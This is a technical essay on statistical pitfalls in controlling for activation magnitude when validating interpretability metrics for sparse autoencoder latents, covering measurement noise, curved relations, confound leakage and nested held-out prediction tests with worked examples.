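Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they still found a false relation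 in 92% of the samples after controlling for the ratings.

More data makes the error worse. The false correlation does not shrink as the sample grows, but its standard error does, so a larger study is more certain to find it significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a nominal 5% test would give a false positive, assuming that the predictor and the control are equally reliable:

| Observations | True correlation of the confounder with each variable | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
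|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Noise in the outcome does less harm than noise in magnitude. In Noël's measurements of 200 latents in six SAEs, the choice of token accounted for 67.4% of the variance in ablation effects, so measuring each latent at only one token gives a noisy outcome. If that noise is independent of the other variables, it hides real relations but doesn't create false ones. The same is true of noise in the metric. Magnitude therefore needs the most careful measurement, even though it is usually the variable researchers care about least.

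How much noise there is depends mainly on how many activations go into each average. Suppose that log magnitude has a standard deviation of 0.6 across latents, as in the earlier example, and that each latent's activations have a standard deviation equal to their mean. An average over n activations then has a reliability of roughly

0.36 / (0.36 + 1/n)

which is 0.59 for 4 activations and 0.97 for 100. A latent that fires on 0.18% of tokens, the average for unstable latents in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, would be active about four times in a sample of 2,048 tokens, the number that Duan used. It would be active over 2,000 times in the 1.31 million tokens that Lim and colleagues used.

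Even a reliability of 0.97 may not be enough in a large study. In the example above, it would leave a partial correlation of 0.034, which would not be statistically significant with 300 latents (t = 0.6) but would be with all 16,384 latents in an SAE (t = 4.4).

A metric can also pass the test by being a second noisy measurement of magnitude. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of the same quantity, each with a reliability of 0.8. The quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 observations, both measures are significant in the same regression more than 65% of the time, because each corrects some of the other's error. A researcher who saw this result could wrongly conclude that the metric and magnitude are different properties.

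Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim. If the claim is about prediction, the metric does help someone who has only the noisy magnitudes. But averaging magnitude over more text might help as much, so the baseline should be the best practical measurement of magnitude. If the claim is about latents of equal magnitude, the result is wrong.

### Estimating and correcting the noise

For an ablation effect, the best remedy is to use the exact perturbation norm at the tokens where the ablation took place. When magnitude has to come from other text, the researcher can estimate its reliability by splitting the documents into two halves, computing every latent's magnitude in each half, and correlating the two sets of values. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this correlation r into the reliability of the full sample:

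reliability = 2r/(1 + r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, a split-half correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a reliability of 0.70, and raising that to 0.95 would take about eight times as much text. The split should be between documents, because tokens from the same document tend to resemble each other, and dividing them between the halves would inflate the correlation. Agreement between halves also does not show whether mean activation was the right measure of magnitude.

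Once the reliability is known, an errors-in-variables model can correct for it by subtracting the noise from the variance of the control. With one noisy control of reliability ρ, the corrected partial correlation is

[ρ·r(x,y) − r(x,m)·r(y,m)] / √[(ρ − r(x,m)²)(ρ − r(y,m)²)]

In the example with a reliability of 0.7, the numerator is 0.392 − 0.392 = 0, so the false correlation disappears. The correction assumes that the error in magnitude is unrelated to the errors in the metric and the outcome. If the researcher computes the metric and magnitude from the same few tokens, an unusual passage can cause errors in both, and the correction no longer holds.

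Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the noise and the regression together. When there is only one measurement of the control, they suggest repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. For the 300 latents, whose metric and ablation effect correlated at 0.7, this gives

| Assumed reliability of magnitude | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
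| 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | −0.21 |

The partial correlation of 0.33 is therefore evidence of predictive power beyond magnitude only if magnitude's reliability is above 0.8. Psychologists conventionally regard 0.8 as acceptable, but at that level noise in measuring magnitude could explain the whole result.

### Curved relations

A perfectly measured control can fail too, if the regression has the wrong shape. Let m be log magnitude, standardized and normally distributed, and suppose that

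x = m² + noise  y = m² + noise

where both noise terms are independent and have a variance of 2. Since m² also has a variance of 2, the metric and the outcome correlate at 0.5. Magnitude is the only reason for this, but neither variable has any linear relation to it, because the covariance of m and m² is the average of m³, which is zero for a distribution symmetric about zero. The regression line is flat, residualization removes nothing, and the partial correlation is still 0.5.

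A slight bend is more likely in practice. If x and y both equal m + 0.3m² plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5, they correlate with each other at 0.70 and with magnitude at 0.77. Adjusting linearly for magnitude leaves a partial correlation of 0.26 (t = 4.7 with 300 latents). Numerical error in KL divergence could produce such a bend by flattening the relation for weak latents. If the metric has its own lower limit, its relation to magnitude could bend in the same place.

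Replacing values with ranks helps when a relation is curved but always rises. It doesn't help with the first example, because ranking m keeps the latents in the same order, so the outcome is still high at both ends and low in the middle. Ranking can also make a straight relation curved. Even when true magnitude explains everything and all three variables are jointly normal, with the correlations of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.56 used above, the partial rank correlation is 0.012 rather than zero, though an error this small is usually negligible.

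Curvature leaves a pattern in the residuals, which the researcher can look for by plotting both sets of residuals against magnitude or regressing them on m² and m³. As with *CircuitLens*, a correlation of zero between the residuals and m is no reassurance.

### Flexible regression and double machine learning

The usual remedy for curvature is to let the data determine the shape. A researcher can replace the straight line with a spline, which joins several smooth curves, or with a machine-learning method such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, showed how to do this and still obtain valid standard errors. For latents, the steps are:

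1. Divide the latents into, say, five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, fit one flexible regression that predicts the metric from the size variables and another that predicts the outcome.
3. Compute both sets of residuals for the fifth group, and repeat until every latent has residuals.
4. Regress the outcome residuals on the metric residuals.

Steps 2 and 3 are cross-fitting. Without it, a flexible regression can fit noise in the same latents it computes residuals for, which makes the residuals too small and can distort the relation between the two sets of residuals.

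The method is called double because it residualizes both variables. With straight lines, residualizing the outcome was optional, but here it protects against mistakes in the fitted curves. If f and g are the true curves for the metric and the outcome, and f̂ and ĝ are the fitted ones, the average product of the two residuals contains the error

average of (f − f̂)(g − ĝ)

When both curves are wrong by about 0.1 standard deviations, the product of their errors is at most about 0.01. If the researcher had residualized only the metric, f − f̂ would be multiplied by all of g, and the resulting error could reach 0.08 when magnitude correlates with the outcome at 0.8. The standard error of the average product for the 300 latents is about 0.025, so the smaller error would be hard to notice and the larger one could produce a false result.

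Chernozhukov and colleagues' standard condition is that the errors in both curves shrink faster than n^(−1/4) as the number of observations n grows. The product of the two errors then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate at which sampling error shrinks. A spline in one size variable can easily meet this condition if the relation is smooth. The condition is much harder to justify with dozens of size variables and 300 latents.

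The groups also have to be independent. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes brain-imaging data that include twins and siblings. If one twin is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a model can do well on the test twin because it was trained on the other. Latents with nearly identical decoder directions and copies of a latent from different SAEs pose the same risk, so each such set should go into a single group.

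Every adjustment method needs assumptions about the shape of the relationship between magnitude and effect. Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved a limit on tests of whether two continuous variables are unrelated once a third is known. If a test keeps its false positive rate at 5% for every distribution in which the two are unrelated given the third, it cannot detect any real relation more than 5% of the time. This is because 300 latents have 300 different magnitudes, so a sufficiently irregular function of magnitude could account for any pattern in the data. To rule out such functions, the researcher has to assume that latents with similar magnitudes have similar expected effects.

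That is a reasonable assumption for ablations, because the effect of an edit normally changes gradually with the size of the edit. But the theorem means that "controlled for magnitude" is an incomplete description of a method. A paper should also report which regression it used and how well that regression predicted the metric and the outcome on held-out latents.

Shah and Peters' test divides the average product of the residuals by its standard error. It is valid under conditions similar to those for double machine learning, but it can miss a relationship that changes direction. For example, if high scores go with larger effects among strong latents and smaller effects among weak ones, the products can average to zero.

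When magnitude is measured with noise, even a flexible regression that fits the measured magnitude well cannot remove the part of the true magnitude that the measurement missed.

### Extreme activations

A few extreme values can determine a regression line. Suppose 1% of tokens have hidden states whose length is 50 standard deviations above the average for the other 99%, so that they account for 96% of the variance in length. Suppose also that the outcome rises by 1 for each standard deviation of length among ordinary tokens, but its average is only 1 higher among extreme tokens than among ordinary ones. A line fitted to all the tokens then has a slope of 0.06, so residualization removes only 6% of the outcome's relation to length among ordinary tokens. If the same thing happens to the metric, the two residuals will correlate strongly because both still depend on length.

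These proportions are realistic. Delisle and Tan found that tokens with very long hidden states made up 1.4% of the total in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.9% in Pythia 1.4B. Such massive activations create the dominant direction described earlier, the first principal component. In Pythia 1.4B, the only model where Delisle and Tan measured this, a hidden state's position along that direction had a correlation above 0.999 with activation norm. The extreme tokens may account for much of this correlation, so it doesn't show that position and norm are as closely correlated among ordinary tokens.

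Explained variance, the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs hidden states, shows how badly a few tokens can distort a summary. If the dominant direction has a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total share unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × share unexplained in all other directions

In Qwen 2.5 7B, w is 99.888%, so the other directions hold 0.112% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's SAEs left 33% of that share unexplained, but this is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so the reported score was 99.96% explained.

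Noël found an error in the opposite direction. One of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs had an explained variance of 0.863 without the first token of each passage and −3.5 with it. Explained variance is one minus the squared error divided by the total variance, so −3.5 means the error was 4.5 times the variance. The SAE reconstructed the first token poorly, with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to the original, compared with about 0.93 for other tokens. Extreme tokens can therefore push explained variance close to 1 or below 0, depending on how well the SAE reconstructs them.

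Noël recommends dropping special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a passage, before pooling any statistic. This works in some models but not in others. Delisle and Tan recalculated the dominant direction's share of the variance after each exclusion:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
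| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Pythia and Qwen, long hidden states also occur at other positions, so the researcher has to filter by length. In an early layer of Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan excluded tokens whose hidden states were more than 5 times the median length. This removed 0.8% of the tokens and reduced the dominant direction's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result, which suggests that the extreme tokens are a separate group rather than the tail of a continuous distribution. In a late layer, the choice of cutoff mattered, because a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens.

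Extreme tokens also help explain why the latents with the largest ablation effects rarely recur in another training run. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the ranking for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. They also tried excluding every latent whose direction had a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 to the dominant direction, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of latents, depending on the model. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 then fell from 0.097 to 0.013. A metric validated on the original top 50 would have been tested mostly on latents that this filter removes.

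Taking logarithms reduces the influence of large values but does not remove it. The simplest check is to repeat the whole adjustment without the most extreme 1% of tokens and latents. If the partial correlation changes substantially, a single figure for all the data is misleading. Dropping the extremes changes the population, so the paper should report the results with and without them.

### Confound leakage

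Residualization can also put magnitude back into the metric in a form that a nonlinear model can use. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with bank data, using a small decision tree to predict which customers would open a term deposit. They shuffled every feature among the customers so that the features contained no information about the outcome. The tree's AUROC on held-out customers was 0.52, close to chance. After they regressed a confounder out of each shuffled feature, the AUROC rose to 0.98.

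Hamdan and colleagues chose the answer itself as the confounder because it was the most extreme case possible. The test customers' features could therefore be adjusted only by using their answers. In the journal version, Hamdan and colleagues (2023) reported a rise from 0.48 to 0.99 for the same test.

The leak is possible because an adjusted feature is calculated by subtracting a multiple of the confounder from the original feature. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.40 among customers who open a deposit and 0.43 among those who don't. Subtracting the group averages gives −0.40 and 0.60 in the first group, and −0.43 and 0.57 in the second. Both groups now average zero, so a linear model finds no difference between them, but a decision tree can still identify the group from the exact values.

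An interpretability metric can leak magnitude in the same way. Suppose a language model rates the clarity of each latent's meaning from 1 to 5, and the researcher subtracts 0.05m, where m is standardized log magnitude. A latent with a rating of 4 and an m of 1.2 gets an adjusted score of 3.94. Rounding the score recovers the rating, and dividing the remaining −0.06 by −0.05 recovers m. A random forest that predicts ablation effects from this score could learn to use the remainder, and so benefit from magnitude's correlation of 0.8 with the effect. Shuffling the ratings before the adjustment wouldn't prevent this, because the slope fitted to a sample of 300 would almost never be exactly zero, and even a tiny slope puts m into the decimals.

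Adjusting continuous features can also leak information about the target if the features are skewed. Hamdan and colleagues generated 100 random features unrelated to a target, then regressed the target out of each one. A random forest trained on the adjusted features explained 23% of the target's variance when the features were skewed, and none when they were normally distributed. The leak grew with the number of features, so adjusting a vector of activations is riskier than adjusting a single metric.

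Removing the target from the features improved the predictions of decision trees on eight of ten standard datasets, random forests and neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five. Linear models showed no leakage. Removing weaker confounders, whose correlations with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, also improved a random forest's predictions on five of the datasets. This leakage occurred even though Hamdan and colleagues fitted the adjustments on the training data alone, so cross-fitting does not prevent it.

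They also found signs of leakage in a medical application. A random forest used 6,016 speech features to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from controls, with an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing depression scores out of the features raised this to 0.91. After the same adjustment, shuffled features reached 0.84, so the depression scores probably accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

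A later study of speech and cognitive tests, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, made slightly better predictions after regressing sex, age and education out of the features, and attributes the improvement to leakage. This is weaker evidence of leakage, because removing a confounder can also improve predictions legitimately, by uncovering a relation that the confounder had masked. Shuffling the features would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

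A prediction that improves after adjustment is a sign of leakage. The researcher can then shuffle the metric among latents, repeat the adjustment, and check whether the prediction is still better than chance. A chance-level result does not rule out leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, adjusting a feature raised the share of variance explained from 29% to 42% purely through leakage, but the shuffled feature explained about zero both before and after adjustment. The leakage depended on how the feature's distribution differed between the two values of the confounder, and shuffling removed that difference.

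With a nonlinear model, it is safer to use the raw metric and magnitude together than to use a residualized metric. The researcher can then compare this model with one that has magnitude alone. Leaked information about magnitude gives no advantage in this comparison, because both models already have the magnitudes.

### Adjusting for noise

Noël's adjustment for near-duplicate latents, mentioned earlier, shows what can happen when there is too little information to estimate a slope. In the control SAE, the slope of the ablation effect on a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour was 2.506, with a p-value of 0.82. The slope was therefore only about 0.23 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 11 and the 95% confidence interval ran from about −19 to 24. The likely reason is that the control SAE had random directions, which do not form near-duplicates, so its latents varied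 little in their similarity to their neighbours. The standard error of a slope is roughly

spread of the residuals / (√n × spread of the predictor)

and becomes very large when the predictor hardly varies. Adjusting a control latent by 0.1 in similarity would change its outcome by 0.25, but the confidence interval for that change runs from −1.9 to 2.4.

The p-value of 0.82 doesn't show that the relation is absent in the control, so it is weak support for Noël's advice to adjust only the trained SAE. The interval includes both zero and slopes much larger than 2.5, so the data cannot establish that the two SAEs differ. The better argument for adjusting only the trained SAE is that random directions contain no near-duplicates to adjust for.

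Adjusting only one group also requires a reference value. If the researcher subtracts b·(z − z₀) from each trained latent's effect, where z is its similarity to its nearest neighbour and b is the slope, the choice of z₀ shifts the group's average. Setting z₀ to the trained group's average similarity leaves the comparison between the groups unchanged. Setting it to the control group's average estimates the average effect the trained latents would have with as few near-duplicates as the controls, which is closer to what the comparison needs. But if few trained latents have similarities that low, the estimate relies on extrapolating the line beyond most of the data.

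Another option is to compare only trained latents whose nearest-neighbour similarity falls within the control group's range. This needs no slope, but the result applies only to latents without near-duplicates. Noël considers matching infeasible because a random SAE has no counterpart for a near-duplicate latent. That problem affects only the near-duplicates, so the other trained latents could still be matched if there are enough of them.

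Using many controls causes a similar problem even when each one varies normally. If a researcher regresses a metric on 50 unrelated variables in a sample of 240 latents, the regression will remove about 21% of the metric's variance by chance. Applied to new latents, the same regression would add about 27% to the variance, because its coefficients are all noise. The researcher would not see this in the fit on the original latents, but on held-out latents the regression would predict the metric worse than the average does. A control that predicts neither the metric nor the outcome on held-out latents adds noise, so the researcher should leave it out unless they had a strong reason to think it was a confounder before seeing the data.

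## Testing whether the metric improves held-out prediction

A researcher can avoid most of the trouble with residuals by leaving the metric as it is and testing whether adding it to the size variables improves predictions for held-out latents.

### The procedure

1. Divide the latents into, say, five groups, keeping related latents together.
2. On four of the groups, fit the best available prediction of the outcome from the size variables alone.
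3. On the same four groups, fit the same kind of model with the metric added.
4. Predict the outcomes in the fifth group with both models, and repeat until every latent has two predictions.
5. Subtract the accuracy of the smaller model from that of the larger one, and put an interval on the difference.

For the 300 latents, magnitude alone explains 0.64 of the variance in the log ablation effect, and adding the metric raises this to 0.678. The gain of 0.038 is the squared semipartial correlation from the section on regression. Both regressions were fitted and evaluated on the same latents. Five-fold cross-validation would lower the figures only slightly, to about 0.637 and 0.674, because there are only two predictors.

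The correction grows with the number of predictors, like the harm from useless controls. A metric of 50 random numbers per latent would raise R² by about 0.06 on the latents used for fitting, more than the real metric does, but lower it to about 0.54 on held-out latents.

The metric's gain is statistically reliable but small in practice. If log KL has a standard deviation of 1.2, as before, the typical prediction error falls from 0.72 to 0.68. The predicted KL divergence is then typically off by a factor of 1.97 instead of 2.05, a difference that an engineer choosing latents to inspect would hardly notice.

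The confidence interval has to be for the difference between the two R² values. Both models predict the same latents and make similar mistakes, so the difference can be estimated much more precisely than either R² alone. Here its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.018 to 0.065. Separate intervals would extend about 0.06 on either side of 0.64 and 0.678, overlapping so widely that a reader might wrongly conclude that the metric adds nothing. To compute the interval for the difference, the researcher can resample the latents with replacement many times and recompute the difference each time.

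*Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (2023) defines what this procedure estimates as the accuracy that the best possible model loses without certain variables. The definition doesn't depend on any algorithm, although the estimate does. Since the best possible model could ignore a useless metric, the true gain can't be below zero, even if the estimate is. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) points out that using a two-sided interval to test against this lower bound reduces power. A one-sided interval is therefore better for testing whether there is any gain, but a researcher who wants to argue that the gain is negligible needs the upper limit of a two-sided interval.

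The baseline has to predict the outcome as well as the size variables allow, because the metric gets credit for anything the baseline misses. In the previous section's example of a slight bend, the metric and the outcome depended on magnitude in the same curved way and had nothing else in common. A straight-line baseline has an R² of 0.595, and adding the metric raises it to 0.624. Adding the square of magnitude instead raises it to 0.702, and adding the metric after that gives no further improvement. The researcher should choose the baseline's form using the training groups before looking at the metric.

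### Adding to the baseline or competing with it

The metric can improve a prediction based on magnitude even if it is the weaker predictor on its own. For the 300 latents, the metric alone gives an R² of 0.49 and magnitude alone gives 0.64, but a model that uses both predicts better than one that uses only magnitude. Comparing the two separately would wrongly suggest that the metric adds nothing.

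Research on probing ran into this problem earlier. Researchers who trained a probe on hidden states to predict a property such as a word's part of speech used to compare its accuracy with that of a probe on a baseline B, such as word embeddings that ignore context. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a hidden state φ that encodes the part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on φ alone would do worse than one on B, yet φ holds exactly the information that B lacks. They proposed measuring

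accuracy with B and φ − accuracy with B and a vector of zeros

The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. This is a nested comparison with the hidden state in the role of the metric.

Conditional probing changed the conclusions about ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take account of context. For part of speech, the usual method of subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of information for the lower layer and 0.16 for the upper. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the gap between the layers had come from information about the word itself that the upper layer had discarded. In the newer model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings also lasted into deeper layers than the usual method had suggested.

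If a metric alone predicts better than the best model using all the size variables, it must contain information they lack. If it predicts worse, it may still contain such information, so the question remains open.

### Latents that are not independent

A random split is a fair test only if the latents are unrelated. In a sample drawn from several layers, the metric and the ablation effect may both rise with depth. The metric could then improve predictions for held-out latents from those layers only by identifying the layer. The researcher can give both predictive models an indicator variable for each layer to test whether the metric distinguishes latents within a layer, or hold out whole layers to test whether the relation carries over to layers absent from the training data. The same choice arises when latents come from several models, training seeds or datasets, and the groups to hold out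 are the ones to which the claim is supposed to extend.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used indicator variables. They built steering vectors for 38 multiple-choice datasets at many layers of six models. Each vector μ is the average difference between the hidden states for desired and undesired answers. They added λμ to the hidden state, where λ sets the steering strength. The outcome, steerability, is how fast the model's preference for the desired answer rises with λ. Their best metric is a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the squared length of μ divided by the total variance within the two groups of hidden states.

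SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76 over all models, and at 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Another metric, the intrinsic dimension of the differences between hidden states, had correlations from 0.16 to 0.39 in the six models, all statistically significant. Its overall correlation was 0.33 after controlling for the dataset, but only 0.07 after controlling for the layer. Its correlation with steerability mostly reflected layer depth, which a researcher who controlled only for the dataset would have missed.

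These are partial correlations within one sample, so they don't show how well SNR would predict steerability for a new dataset, which is the practical use that Bhattarai and Alhanai propose. Holding out whole datasets would test that and give a more realistic interval. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report a correlation of 0.69 with an interval of 0.65 to 0.74, counting each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. These observations aren't independent, because neighbouring layers give similar values for the same dataset. If all the layers were near-copies, the effective sample would be 38, and the interval would run from 0.48 to 0.83.

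SNR also depends on the length of μ, which neither control removes. An edit of strength λ has a perturbation norm of λ‖μ‖, so a longer μ produces a larger edit at the same strength. Steerability should then rise with ‖μ‖ even if the direction is no better, and SNR has ‖μ‖² in its numerator. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator and denominator separately on 26 of the datasets and found that SNR usually predicted steerability better than either. But this comparison doesn't test whether SNR improves predictions that already use the length. A nested test would start with log ‖μ‖ and add the log of the total variance, the only other component of SNR.

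### How the baseline decides the result

Lim and colleagues predicted which latents recur across training seeds from six statistics of a single SAE. The one they highlight is neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Their headline result is that all six statistics together reach an AUROC of 0.869, against 0.610 for activation frequency alone. Other baselines give very different gains from the same data:

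| Comparison | Baseline | With addition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six statistics over frequency | 0.610 | 0.869 | 0.259 |
| Crowding over frequency | 0.610 | 0.818 | 0.208 |
| All six statistics over mean activation | 0.780 | 0.869 | 0.089 |
| Crowding over the other five statistics | 0.837 | 0.869 | 0.032 |

Lim and colleagues chose frequency as the baseline because earlier work had linked it to stability, but it was a weak size variable here. Removing it from the full set does not reduce predictive performance, while removing mean activation reduces it by 0.037, slightly more than removing crowding does. The gain of 0.259 therefore mainly measures how much better other statistics predict than frequency does, and two of those statistics measure magnitude.

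One of the two is mean activation. The other is reconstruction contribution, the rise in the SAE's squared error when a latent's activation a is set to zero. If e is the error before the removal and d has length one, the rise is

‖e + a·d‖² − ‖e‖² = a² + 2a(d·e)

When the error has no component along d, only a² is left, and averaging over dimensions divides it by a constant. This statistic is therefore close to a mean squared activation. It reaches 0.802 alone, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.002 because mean activation supplies nearly the same information.

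A statistic can therefore be important even if removing it causes only a small loss, because other statistics may carry the same information. The six losses add up to only 0.084, while the full model is 0.369 above chance, so most of the predictive information is available from more than one statistic. To test whether crowding predicts more than magnitude, the baseline should include frequency, mean activation and reconstruction contribution together. Adding crowding to a baseline with these three and two encoder statistics raises AUROC by 0.032, so crowding does carry information that the other five lack. With this gain, the chance of ranking a random stable latent below a random unstable one falls from 16.3% to 13.1%.

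Differences in the baseline also distort comparisons between settings. The six statistics predict stability about equally well at k = 64 (0.868) and k = 128 (0.863), but their gain over frequency falls from 0.262 to 0.185 because frequency predicts better at k = 128. In GPT-2 small, the six statistics reach only 0.820, but their gain is 0.328 because frequency predicts no better than chance there.

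Lim and colleagues also tested their classifier on SAEs it had not seen. On another seed, it scored within 0.0013 of a classifier trained on that seed's own labels. This is a mild test, because a stable latent by definition has a close counterpart in the other SAEs, so many test latents had near-copies in the training data. A logistic regression on six statistics has little capacity to memorize these copies, but a more flexible model could benefit from them. A classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million training tokens scored only 0.697 on the same SAEs at a billion. A classifier from the small model Pythia-70m scored 0.414 on GPT-2, which is worse than chance. Lim and colleagues raised this to 0.772 by rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own means and spreads. These scales differ between models, so a test on a new model should include the rescaling step.

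### A metric that added nothing

Biologists have trained transformers on gene activity in millions of single cells. These models' attention heads move information between genes and yield a score for each pair of genes. Many researchers have taken a high score as a sign that one gene regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this interpretation on experiments that silenced one gene at a time and recorded which others responded.

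The main test used 280 silenced genes and 1,999 possible targets for each, or 559,720 pairs, of which 2.8% showed a response. The metric was each pair's attention score in a model called Geneformer. The size variables described only the target gene: the mean and variance of its activity, and the share of cells in which the experiment failed to detect it. Kendiukhov also tested the correlation between the two genes' activity across cells.

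The size variables alone reached an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004, with an interval of −0.001 to 0.000, and adding correlation changed it by −0.002. Kendiukhov argues that 559,720 pairs are enough to detect a gain of 0.005 with near certainty. The pairs aren't independent, since they come from only 280 experiments, but the interval for attention was computed by resampling whole experiments and still excludes a gain of that size.

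All the pairs for one silenced gene stayed in the same group, but target genes still appeared on both sides of the split. A flexible model could have identified a target gene from its size variables and memorized how often it responds, which would have strengthened the baseline and left less for attention to add. Kendiukhov therefore repeated the test with target genes held out, and again with both silenced and target genes held out. Attention changed the AUROC by −0.0003 each time. With boosted decision trees and a measure that gives more weight to the rare responses, the largest gain from attention was 0.009, less than 4% of the baseline's score.

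Kendiukhov ran two other checks and repeated everything on a second type of cell. K562 cells come from a leukaemia, and RPE1 cells come from the retina.

| Test (AUROC or change in AUROC) | K562 attention | K562 correlation | RPE1 attention | RPE1 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.704 | 0.703 | 0.747 | 0.658 |
| Added to size variables | −0.0004 | −0.002 | +0.0001 | −0.0006 |
| Before and after residualization | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.722 → 0.527 | 0.656 → 0.692 |
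| Score alone, matched targets | 0.609 | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| Added to size variables, matched targets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In RPE1 cells, attention alone clearly beat correlation. A researcher who compared only those two scores would have concluded that the transformer had learned something about regulation, but attention added 0.0001 to an AUROC of 0.942.

Correlation did better in the residualization test, where it kept about 91% of its above-chance performance in K562 cells. But that test measured how well a score predicts whether a database lists the pair as a known regulatory relationship, and a score can do this without improving the prediction of whether the target responds to silencing. The choice of control mattered as much as the choice of outcome. Attention kept about a quarter of its signal when Kendiukhov controlled for the size variables. When the control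 was instead the correlation between the two genes, attention kept 97%, with a partial correlation with the database listing of 0.353 against a raw 0.363.

In RPE1 cells, correlation performed better after residualization, which Kendiukhov attributes to suppression. Suppression occurs when some of a metric's variation comes from a size variable and is unrelated to the outcome, so adjusting for size removes irrelevant variation. For example, if a metric correlates with the outcome at 0.3 and with magnitude at 0.6, and magnitude is unrelated to the outcome, the partial correlation is 0.3/√(1 − 0.36), or 0.375. Leakage from the flexible regression could also produce such a rise, but in the nested comparison, where leakage doesn't help, correlation still added nothing.

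Kendiukhov paired each responding target with others that had similar size variables, and attention alone still scored 0.609, but adding it to the size variables did not improve prediction. Imperfect matching could explain this discrepancy if attention picked up the remaining size differences. Attention scores may also have a different scale for each silenced gene. That would affect the combined model, which applies the same rule to all experiments, but not the 0.609, which averages the results within single experiments. Ranking the scores within each experiment before adding them to the model would show whether the null result depends on these differences in scale.

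Kendiukhov also switched off parts of Geneformer. Switching off the 50 attention heads that best recovered known regulation left the attention scores' AUROC almost unchanged (0.701 against 0.704), while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. But switching off 50 random heads had no effect either, so this is weak evidence that the selected heads matter less than others. Several interventions in layers 13 to 15 gave exactly 0.704, which is also the AUROC of layer 13's attention scores. If Kendiukhov took the scores from layer 13 after each intervention too, switching off the heads of layer 14 or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15 could not have changed them, because the model computes layer 13's attention scores first. The main evidence against attention is therefore the nested comparisons.

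### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 0.03 means one thing when the baseline leaves 0.04 to explain and another when it leaves 0.40. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging probes by the share of the possible gain that they achieve. The floor is the best R² that a chosen set of simple inputs O allows, and the ceiling is the best that the full input I allows:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)]/Var(T)  ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)]/Var(T)

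Here T is the quantity the probe predicts, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains in T once O is known. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. If R²(O,H) is the accuracy of a probe that has both the simple inputs and the hidden state H, its share of the headroom is

[R²(O,H) − floor] / [ceiling − floor]

The numerator is Hewitt and colleagues' conditional gain. Garg's main score uses a probe on the hidden state alone in place of R²(O,H). If all the predictors are the best possible, this substitution can lower the score but not raise it.

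Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies. Each study reports an effect and its sampling variance, but the true effects also vary between studies by an amount that the model has to infer. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both kinds of variance, and the simple inputs were the sampling variances. When Garg moved to data in which sampling noise dominates, the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33 because the data contained less information about the variation between studies. The conditional gain also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31, but the share stayed at 0.95, so the smaller gain doesn't mean that the representation lost half its information.

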